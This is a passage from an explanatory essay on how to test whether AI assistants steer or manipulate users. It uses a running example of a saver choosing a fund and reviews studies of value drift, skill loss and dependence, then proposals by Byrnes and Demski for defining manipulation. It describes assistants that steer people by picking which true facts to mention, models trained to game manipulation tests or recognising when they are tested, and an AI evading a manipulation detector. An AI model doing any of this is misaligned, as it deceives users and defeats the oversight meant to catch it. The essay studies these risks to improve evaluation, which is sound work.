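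Private choices are also harder to test this way, because a deliberative poll concerns policies that would apply to everyone, whereas the right decision about the fund depends on each saver's plans. Even if most of a hundred typical savers decided to buy after studying the fund, their choice would be a poor guide for Maya, who needs her money next year. For a fairer comparison, the tester could recruit savers who also hope to buy a flat soon, and give them the fund's documents, an independent adviser and a few days to think. The tester could then raise the fee for half of them, and for half of a similar group who used the assistant, and compare how the two groups reacted to the increase.

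None of the evaluations in the table varies the reasons for a choice to see whether people's choices change with them.

| Evaluation | What the testers vary | What they measure | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | The model's instructions, and conversation or cards | Beliefs, small commitments and manipulative techniques | Whether people would still follow the model if its case were worse |
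| Sturgeon and colleagues | The model and the simulated user's message | The model's conduct in one reply | Any effect on a person |
| MIT Media Lab | The model and the simulated user's age and situation | The model's conduct over a conversation | Any effect on a person |
| Anthropic's campaign test | The model, the scenario and its difficulty | How well the model runs a campaign | Whether real people would trust or believe it |
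| Hewitt and colleagues | The model, the proposals and whether people discuss them | Whether opinions move as they did after deliberation | Whether good reasons caused the change |

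## Can the test detect slow changes in a person's values and abilities?

Most of these evaluations cover a single conversation, but people may use the same assistant every day for years. Asking savers about their aims just before a session wouldn't reveal the slow change in Maya's case, because she would report aims that the assistant had already changed. The tester would list the fund's growth as an important reason, leave out the three-year penalty because Maya no longer plans to buy a flat, and give her a high score.

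Long use of the assistant could also weaken Maya's abilities without changing her aims. She might still want a flat but stop looking for penalties because the assistant usually finds them. A test that let her keep using the assistant would not detect this loss.

### When is a change of values legitimate?

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on what the person ends up valuing. The result is awkward to judge because the change also alters the standard for judging it. Maya would condemn her new values if she judged them by her old ones, but she now judges them by the new ones and approves.

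Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a concert, but he suspects that jazz has a value he can't yet appreciate. He spends weeks listening to it attentively until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed.

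These cases differ in self-determination, or how far the person directs the process, and in whether the person can still correct course by slowing, stopping or redirecting it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to choose. Finley falls in between. Nobody forced them to watch, but they never set out to like jazz, and the company's commercial interests shaped what they saw.

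Maya is most like Finley. She started using the assistant to plan meals and check spelling, not to reconsider what she wanted from life. Whether she could have corrected course depends partly on whether she noticed her aims changing.

Ammann offers her account as a starting point and wants to test it on harder cases such as parenting and education. One objection is that ordinary social life also changes people's values without their asking. Someone who joins a new group of friends may start by acting as if she shares their values and eventually come to hold them. She didn't plan this, but few people would call it illegitimate.

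If self-determination means planning the change, the objection shows that it is too strict. The ability to correct course is a better standard for a tester, because the woman can usually still see her old friends, and a tester can check whether she does. Even this standard would exclude some good changes, since a few worthwhile commitments, such as having a child, are hard to abandon halfway. Ammann accepts this drawback. She would not press a button that made everyone peaceful unless people could reverse its effect on themselves.

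Her account, like the historical conditions that separate Ann from Beth, requires evidence about the past. It also fits Graff's coherence condition, which allows Maya to give up her plan as long as she does so knowingly. But a tester should not insist that Maya's old values contained the reasons for her new ones, since Daniel, when he began, could not have said what was good about jazz.

### Losing autonomy in one area of skill

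A person can also lose control over one kind of decision while keeping it over others. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself within a particular area of skill. It requires both competence in that area and values that are authentically one's own. A doctor who relies on AI might lose this autonomy in diagnosis and still run the rest of her life as before.

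Opaque advice threatens competence because most AI systems give no sign that they are failing. A radiologist can see when a patient has spoiled an MRI scan by breathing, but she may be unable to tell when an AI's diagnosis is unreliable and should be questioned. If she also gets less practice at diagnosis, she becomes even less able to notice the AI's mistakes.

The threat to values comes from changes people don't notice. Buijsman and colleagues argue that someone can judge whether a new value fits her central commitments only if she can become aware of it. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote about social media with a biased AI assistant and later expressed opinions closer to the assistant's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't. The experiment was short, so the idea that such shifts build up over years is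 still a hypothesis.

They propose several design measures:

- *Warnings.* The system tells users when a case is unlike those it learnt from, or when it may have missed a relevant fact. One system that screens for opioid addiction, for example, can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet.
- *Separate roles.* People do a whole task themselves instead of correcting an AI's attempt. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests. This detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists.
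- *Practice without AI.* Professionals regularly do the task alone, much as pilots keep up their training.
- *Positive friction.* The system interrupts users at chosen moments so that they reflect on what they want.
- *Adaptation.* The system adjusts to each user's values so that users don't drift towards the system's.

They acknowledge that some of these measures still lack evidence. Separate roles look most promising, because the radiologist keeps practising and patients still benefit from the AI. Adaptation is riskier because an assistant that adapts to Maya's values may also adapt to her mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the most common cause was an assistant agreeing too readily with what users already thought.

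### Abilities after the AI has gone

Experiments have found that people who have just used AI can do worse without it than people who never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for the group that had worked alone. The gap was wider in the first experiment (57% versus 74%), but its method of excluding weak participants probably made the AI group look worse.

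How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had performed similarly on a pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about getting the problems right, which didn't affect their pay.

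A 15-minute session can't show that people lost a skill, because they may have just missed some practice or been annoyed at losing a helper that did the work. Longer studies address the question more directly, but their designs are weaker. Trattner (2026) reviews several of them in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, though other things may have changed in the meantime. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered scores in closed-book exams. Karny and colleagues, however, found no loss of skill after AI help with a decision-making task, so such losses are not inevitable.

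Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered if she has GPS. They think the loss matters when she needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge what is important to her or act on that judgment. Maya can safely forget how to calculate a 2% fee as long as she still thinks to ask what the fee is.

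### Values after a conversation

Even an assistant that tries to stay neutral can briefly change which values people emphasise. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. For the second dilemma, three-quarters of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

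People who had talked to a model then gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests, especially achievement and status, and less to tradition and concern for others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire with a six-point scale, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma in the same session. A tester who measured values only after a delay would miss an influence that was present when people gave their advice. Measuring them only immediately might lead a tester to mistake a temporary change for a lasting one. Participants' ratings of the AI did not predict how much their values had shifted.

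Changes last longer when the AI argues for a position. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate wrongdoing on a nine-point scale and then discuss it with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 who returned. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle by chance. The researchers report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation, but the comparison scenarios started with much less extreme ratings.

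The study most relevant to a test of responsiveness is Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built one version of GPT-4o that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts, and in half of them the act did more good than harm. Among other things, the researchers measured how much more often a person accepted the act when it did more good than harm. This amounts to a reason effect with the consequences as the reason.

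Among 274 Americans, this measure was 0.67 standard deviations higher after discussing the dilemmas with the consequence-based model than after judging them alone, and 0.75 lower after discussing them with the rule-based model. In a separate experiment with 124 people, users of the two models differed by 0.98 standard deviations immediately afterward and by 0.73 two weeks later. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

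A reason effect can therefore fall because someone's values have changed, even if her reasoning is as good as before. Someone who thinks morality consists mainly of rules would say users of the rule-based model had improved. The tester can't settle whether morality consists mainly of rules, but she can find out whether the participants chose to change their minds about it.

### Signs of dependence in real conversations

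None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use, but records of real conversations can at least show how often people hand over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They counted a conversation as potentially distorting value judgements if the user delegated moral questions to the assistant. The severe level included statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

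Severe cases of each kind occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Distorted beliefs were the most common risk, at 0.076%. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, users had the AI write entire messages to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged. Some later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

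The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened. They found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but never for value judgements. That last result is weak evidence about slow change, because their method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Maya would see no problem to mention. Users' ratings have a similar weakness. Conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief received more approval than average, while those with signs of regretted actions received less.

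In another sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the assistant had changed, its users had changed, or different users were giving ratings. They also couldn't tell whether anyone was becoming more dependent over time, because they saw only separate conversations.

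### Following the same people for months

To detect slow changes, a tester has to measure the same people repeatedly. Trattner proposes a design for AI fact-checking tools that a tester could adapt for Maya's assistant. He would measure people's ability without AI, randomly assign them to different kinds of practice, and test them without AI again after a delay, using new claims so that they can't answer from memory. Between the two tests, he would switch the tool on for some questions and off for others to see how much it contributes while in use.

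For the fund, a longitudinal test could run as follows:

1. Before savers get the assistant, the tester records what they want and what would count as a good reason to change their minds. She measures their reason effects without AI, using hypothetical funds with different fees, penalties and growth.
2. She randomly gives some of them the assistant for six months, and the others only brochures and a search engine.
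3. Each month she tests them on new funds without AI, and sometimes with it.
4. At the end she removes the assistant for a few weeks, tests them again, and checks whether they can reverse any change in their aims.

Suppose all the savers want to buy a flat soon, and the tester tries two assistants. The table gives invented results from the final test without AI.

| Savers | Reason effect of the penalty | Reason effect of the fund's growth | Still want a flat |
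|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Brochures and search engine | 0.45 | 0.30 | 85% |
| Assistant A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 30% |
| Assistant B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 85% |

Users of both assistants now largely ignore the penalty, but for different reasons. Most of A's users have given up on buying a flat and respond more strongly to growth, so their values have probably changed. Most of B's users still want a flat but overlook the penalty that would stop them buying one, which suggests they have lost the skill or habit of looking for it. A tester who saw only the final results and judged savers by their current aims would detect the problem with B but miss the one with A.

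The result again depends on the comparison group. In an example from Trattner, people judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no practice. Practising with AI helps them more than not practising, but no more than practising alone.

To test whether A's users can correct course, the tester could show them their original aims, the best case for buying a flat and their own conversations with the assistant. If some want their old plan back but keep returning to the assistant and buying funds, they have lost some of the ability that Ammann considers essential. If others say they dropped the flat because they now expect to move city, which they had named in advance as a good reason, their change looks legitimate. A saver who gives a reason she hadn't foreseen needs a closer look, but her case might be like Daniel's.

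### Changes that would still escape

The hardest case is a saver who reads all this and is content, because the tester can't tell from her satisfaction whether she is free to go back or has become unable to want to. The tester could learn more by giving another group an assistant with the opposite goal. If savers came to prefer whatever their assistant favoured, that would be a goal effect on their values. But deliberately changing people's life plans for an experiment would be hard to justify, so testers might have to compare products already on sale, whose users may differ to begin with.

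People also drop out of long trials. The savers most dependent on the assistant may be the least willing to spend weeks without it, and if they leave, the results will make the assistant look safer than it is. Asking about penalties every month could teach savers to notice them, so the tester needs a group that she tests only at the end.

Rare harms are also easy to miss. If an assistant seriously distorted the values of one user in 1,000, a trial with 500 users would have about a 61% chance of including none of the affected users.

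A trial can detect only changes that happen after it starts and that differ between groups. Many savers have already used assistants for years, so the aims they have at the start may partly come from an assistant. Savers in the group without the assistant will still talk to friends and colleagues who use it. If a popular assistant gradually made a whole society care less about owning a home, both groups would change together, and the trial would detect almost none of the change.

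## Could a skilled persuader pass the test and still steer the person?

A persuader can also escape detection within a single conversation by telling Maya only true and relevant things and letting her weigh them herself.

### Leading someone with true facts

Suppose six facts bear on whether Maya should buy the fund. She gives each a weight that suits her plans, adds up the weights of the facts she has heard, and buys if the total is above zero.

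| Fact about the fund | Weight for Maya |
|---|---|
| It has grown faster than her account for ten years | +5 |
| It spreads her money across hundreds of companies | +3 |
| Part of any gain is free of tax | +2 |
| It charges a penalty for withdrawing within three years | −6 |
| It could lose a third of its value in a bad year | −4 |
| It charges a fee of 2% a year | −2 |

If Maya heard all six facts, the total would be −2 and she would leave her savings where they are. But few conversations cover everything, so the company tells its assistant to mention four facts, two on each side, and always to include the fee. Even under this rule, an assistant trying to sell the fund can mention the growth, the spread of companies, the possible loss and the fee. The total is then +2, and Maya buys. An assistant trying to put her off can mention the spread, the tax relief, the penalty and the fee. The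 total is then −3, and she doesn't buy. In both conversations, everything she hears is true and she weighs all of it.

The order of the facts can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant would give all six facts, but Maya stops listening once her total reaches 6 in either direction because the answer seems clear. She reaches +8 and buys if the assistant starts with the growth and the spread, but if it starts with the penalty, she reaches −6 and hears nothing more.

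*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this kind of steering. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target knows only some of the proposals' effects and at first prefers proposal C. It would prefer B if it knew all the effects, but it will prefer A, the persuader's goal, if it learns just two particular facts. In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its preference only in response to information, not charm. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

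o3 is an old model by now, so its failure says little about current ones. Maya's assistant may not need to find anything out anyway, since she has been telling it about her plans for months. People were also easier to move than the program. When human targets replaced it, o3 outperformed human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the targets knew and valued.

Maya could protect herself if she knew what the assistant was trying to do. She might also learn from experience whether its advice is good, but Jones, Wong and colleagues found that people need outside help to do this (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an AI that argued for a right or a wrong answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently accurate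 assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. A saver gets feedback on a fund years later, if at all, and even then she can't easily tell bad advice from a bad market.

### What the two measures would detect

The reason effect, which is how much a relevant fact changes the share of people who buy, can be perfect in this example. Suppose 100 savers share Maya's weights, and a 6% fee would weigh −6 instead of −2. At that fee, the selling assistant's best selection under the company's rule totals −2, so none of the savers buy. All of them buy at the low fee, so the reason effect is 1. If they had heard all six facts, the penalty would have stopped them from buying at either fee, and the reason effect would have been 0. A tester who varied only the fee would therefore rate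 the steering assistant above one that told savers everything.

The steering shows up in the goal effect, which is how much the share of savers who buy changes when only the assistant's goal changes. At the 2% fee, everyone buys after talking to the selling assistant and nobody buys after talking to the discouraging one, so the goal effect is 1. At 6% it is 0, because nobody buys after talking to either assistant. The tester therefore has to measure the goal effect in cases where persuasion can still change the decision. Varying the penalty would also reveal the steering, because fully informed savers would buy only if the fund dropped the penalty, whereas the selling assistant's savers buy with or without it.

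But sometimes nobody can observe the assistant with a different goal. An outside tester may have no access to its instructions, or the model may refuse the reversed ones. Comparing it with rival products won't help if they all lean the same way. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (not the McKenna who challenged Fischer and Ravizza) thinks this kind of concentration is the main danger of persuasive AI. Only a few companies can afford to build such systems, McKenna argues, and they could produce so many arguments that they determine which ones the rest of us hear. On this view, changing your mind because a chatbot gave you good arguments isn't irrational.

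A tester in this position can still compare the assistant's selection with a random one. There are six ways to pick two facts on each side when the fee must be among them, and Maya would buy after seeing two of them. If random selections lead a third of savers to buy and the assistant's selections lead all of them to, the assistant is steering, whatever its goal. The comparison requires a complete list of the relevant facts, which someone could write for a fund but could hardly write for a decision about whether to leave a husband.

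### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that there is a precise line between guiding people and manipulating them. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026), he looks for a definition of manipulation that engineers could build into the motives of a future AI. The definition would have to withstand pressure from the AI's other motives. He fears, for example, that an AI that wanted people to feel pleasure and also wanted to follow their norms would gradually shift the norms until they allowed whatever produced the most pleasure.

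Byrnes argues that we ordinarily treat a person's wants as if nothing had caused them. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the act back to Bob's will instead of yours and say he manipulated you. But every want has causes, such as hormones, upbringing and other people's conversation. The better an AI understood those causes, the less sense it would make for the AI to ask whether a choice was truly yours. We also call influence "counsel" if we approve of it and "manipulation" if we don't. Byrnes points out that people who become good at influencing others seldom think of themselves as manipulators, and he expects an AI could excuse itself in the same way.

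He then goes through the alternatives he knows of and finds none that solves his problem.

| Proposed rule for the AI | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Leave people wanting what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing | Plain true information can change what people want |
| Move people only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions | He has no idea how to train an AI to have so abstract a goal, and the reflection may have no definite result |
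| Learn to protect its own goals, then protect people's in the same way | An AI with a fixed goal has nothing like people's uncertainty about what they want |
| Protect people's ability to reach predictable ends by unpredictable means | A brainwashed person can pursue an implanted goal very cleverly |
| Avoid having large effects | Good counsel can have large effects too |
| Preserve the ability to pursue many different goals | This still treats choices as if they had no earlier causes |
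| Follow whatever rules of blame and punishment give people good incentives | Game theory tends to take people's basic goals as given |
| Learn which interactions people judge to be good | The AI could gradually change their judgements |

Max Harms, who had suggested the first rule as a stopgap, replies in the comments that it concerns people's basic values, not their plans. An AI could tell him that the shop is shut, which would change his plan to go there, but it should not tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes concedes that he may have overstated his objection, but he still doesn't know how to train an AI to respect the distinction. The distinction is useful in Maya's case, where news of the penalty changes her plan but months of talk about getting rich change what she wants. Harms acknowledges that his rule, like any simple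 penalty on changing what people want, would also discourage welcome changes of values.

Byrnes likes another proposal better, an AI that informs people but doesn't care what they end up wanting. It would have no preferred outcome to steer Maya towards. He still rejects it, because what he most wants AI to do is discover surprising truths and get people to understand them. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and plans how to clear up the confusion. An AI that did this would be trying to change people's beliefs, which often changes their desires too.

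One commenter suggests that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments without favoring any particular conclusion. This seems right but incomplete. A developer could reward an assistant when savers can explain the fund's drawbacks, whatever they then decide. But an assistant could help Maya understand four facts perfectly and never mention the other two, so the reward would have to depend on her understanding all six.

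### Does it matter that people are predictable?

Compatibilists can accept everything Byrnes says about causes. Someone who knows Maya well can predict that she will refuse a 6% fee, because she responds to fees. A saver who buys whatever the assistant praises is just as predictable, but those choices depend on the praise rather than on the fees. A tester can measure that difference even if every choice has a cause.

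Some commenters make similar points. One describes the will as an appetite for what a person's reason perceives as good, which experience and education can shape without making it any less hers. Another, without mentioning free will, describes deception as one party telling another falsehoods or partial truths, and the second acting on the resulting false beliefs in a way that serves the first. Byrnes answers that he wanted to show that we shouldn't assume a precise concept of manipulation exists to be discovered. He didn't mean that every example depends on the intuition about free will.

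The compatibilist reply shows that counsel and manipulation aren't the same just because all wants have causes. It is a weaker answer to the persuader with six facts, who relies on Maya's responsiveness to reasons. The more dependably she responds to each fact, the more accurately the persuader can choose facts that will lead her to a particular decision. Pereboom's example of the manipulated Plum raises the same difficulty for theories of responsibility. The reply also depends on our knowing which reasons are good ones.

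Byrnes wants a rule that an extremely capable AI could follow without finding a way around it, but a tester needs only evidence that people can interpret. Several commenters think that people can draw a usable line even if nobody can define it. One grants that the problem has no exact solution but expects human judgement to give decent results. Another points out that people can consent to having their minds changed, as in therapy or coaching, though a third replies that some clients later feel that their therapist or coach manipulated them. Byrnes notes that someone who has been brainwashed will be very happy with the result, so a tester who relies on human judges should choose people who haven't been talking to the assistant themselves, and should ask them about the methods before they see the outcome.

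### Who decides what counts as a good reason?

Human judges can disagree about reasons, and a judge who overrules Maya about what should matter to her is being paternalistic. There are broadly three ways to set the standard.

Letting the person decide which facts she should be given respects her most. But she can't ask for facts she has never heard of, and an assistant may already have changed her aims.

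Experts can set the standard by listing the reasons that ought to count. This works well for the penalty but badly for a saver who knowingly pays 6% because the fund invests in her home town. She would look unresponsive to fees when she simply values something else more. Defining good reasons by the listener's interests has the same weakness, because someone must say what those interests are. One commenter on Byrnes's post proposes evolutionary fitness, but by that measure good advice about contraception might count as manipulation.

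The third option is to agree on a procedure, such as deliberation among people who disagree. Another commenter describes a more abstract procedure, based on his understanding of work by the research group ARC Theory. Suppose an AI can give you experiences that make you care more about cats or more about dogs. The first moves you by half a point, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. The later experiences together can never outweigh the first, so an AI that controls the order controls which animal you end up preferring. The procedure is to consider all the people you might become under the AI's different possible actions, and to allow only actions that those people would on the whole approve of. If each side has the same number of experiences, the possible people average out to where you are now, and the AI has little room to push you. If one powerful experience favours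 cats and none favours dogs, the answer depends on how likely you were to have that experience anyway, which someone has to decide.

It still seems best for the test to list the facts that bear on Maya's own aims, but people with opposing interests should agree on the list and experts should check the facts. But Robin McKenna argues that even if everyone agreed on the conditions for acceptable persuasion, they would disagree about whether a given system met them, so the rules would become another source of conflict. If a health service used a chatbot to recommend a new vaccine, people who trust the vaccine might think the service met every condition, while people who don't might think it met none.

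That is a serious problem for any rule that depends on which conclusion is true. Testing for a reason effect only requires agreement about whether a fact counts for or against a conclusion, which is much easier to get than agreement about the conclusion itself. For example, people who disagree about the vaccine can agree that a higher rate of side effects would count against it, so a tester can check whether the chatbot's users become more reluctant when the rate is higher. In some disputes, people won't agree even about how a fact counts, such as when one side thinks it is decisive and the other thinks it is irrelevant.

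How the results are used also matters. If a regulator makes a company mention the penalty, Maya can still buy the fund. But if the company loses money whenever savers ignore the penalty, its assistant may start nagging them about it. A measure designed to protect savers' control would then give the company a new reason to pressure them.

### When developers train for the score

Nagging is an example of a general problem, often called Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. An assistant trained to produce a high reason effect for fees could learn to explain fees clearly and leave out everything else. It could also make savers so afraid of fees that they refused a sensible fund when its fee rose from 2% to 2.01%, or tell them what to do without giving reasons.

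Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, explains why more training might make this worse. He imagines a system that learns to predict which reasoning people will endorse, then searches for the reasoning they would endorse most. He expects the top result to exploit some quirk in people's judgement, because an extreme search finds cases where meeting a standard doesn't serve its purpose. In the comments on Byrnes's post, one person would tell a future AI to avoid anything its user would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. Another replies that an AI with some further aim, such as a world full of pink ponies, would look for ways to influence him without setting off the manipulation detector. The first thinks that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction would have no motive to evade it. That may be true, but a tester can't assume that a product wants to follow the instruction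 when its maker earns a commission.

Keeping some reasons secret from the developer would help. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to be clear about three of the six facts, and a tester privately picks two of the six to vary. The chance that both are among the trained three is one in five. If the tester draws from a long list and changes it each time, the easiest way to pass may be to tell savers whatever matters. But the list has to contain different kinds of facts, because an assistant that has learned to mention every charge will do well on a new charge and still omit the risk of loss.

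Independent testers are also needed, because a developer who knows the secret list can train for it, even by accident. They should work with real users where they can, because models can often recognise a test. Using several measures at once would also make cheating harder. Testers could use the goal effect to detect an assistant that tells obedient savers what to do, and a trivial change in the fee to detect one that frightens them. A firm that passed all these checks by giving savers the facts and letting them decide would not be gaming the test.

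Demski also suggests quantilising as a precaution when standards are imperfect, which means choosing at random among the options that score well instead of taking the best one. Regulators could apply the same idea by setting a pass mark and giving no credit above it. Companies would then have less reason to search for extreme cases where a high score no longer reflects what the standard is meant to measure.

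### Legitimate deliberation

Demski also offers a different standard. He begins with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about rain if learning that Bob puts the chance between 70% and 80% would lead her to put it there too. In symbols, writing A for Alice's probability and B for Bob's, she endorses his opinion about *x* when

A(*x*, given that B(*x*) lies between *a* and *b*) also lies between *a* and *b*.

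The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should defer to their own future opinions. There are obvious exceptions, such as what you will believe a year from now about yesterday's lunch, or what you will believe when drunk. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it comes from the kind of reasoning we ought to endorse, which may differ from the kind we do endorse. In his reply to Byrnes, he gives the example of heroin. Many people expect they would enjoy it and want more, and they avoid it partly because they don't regard that change in their wants as legitimate.

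He applies this to how an AI learns from people. An AI that treats all future feedback as correct can gain by manipulating people into approving. It has no reason to do so if it gives weight only to feedback that people arrive at legitimately, because it then learns nothing from manipulated approval. He doesn't think legitimacy has a simple definition either. He lists dozens of features that might contribute to it, including that the reasoning is valid, that it survives attempts to disprove it, that people have had a chance to object, and that nobody produced it in order to reach a particular conclusion.

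According to one item on his list, reasoning is more legitimate if no equally legitimate argument leads to the opposite conclusion. The selling assistant's four facts fail this condition, because the discouraging assistant can make an equally good case under the same rules. A tester could also ask Maya in advance whether she would trust the opinion she would form after hearing four facts that a salesman had picked, and whether she would trust the one she would form after hearing all six. Her answers would concern the process, so the tester wouldn't have to decide whether she ought to buy.

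This standard can catch something the reason effect misses, but it is a research proposal, and nobody can yet calculate a score from it. Demski hopes that a system with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would work with people to improve it, but he admits that missing even a few methods of manipulation could easily be catastrophic, even if many others were ruled out. A commenter adds that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, and that different versions could lead to results their supporters would each reject. For example, Maya might trust a decision that had survived an argument with her sister, while her sister would trust only an accountant.
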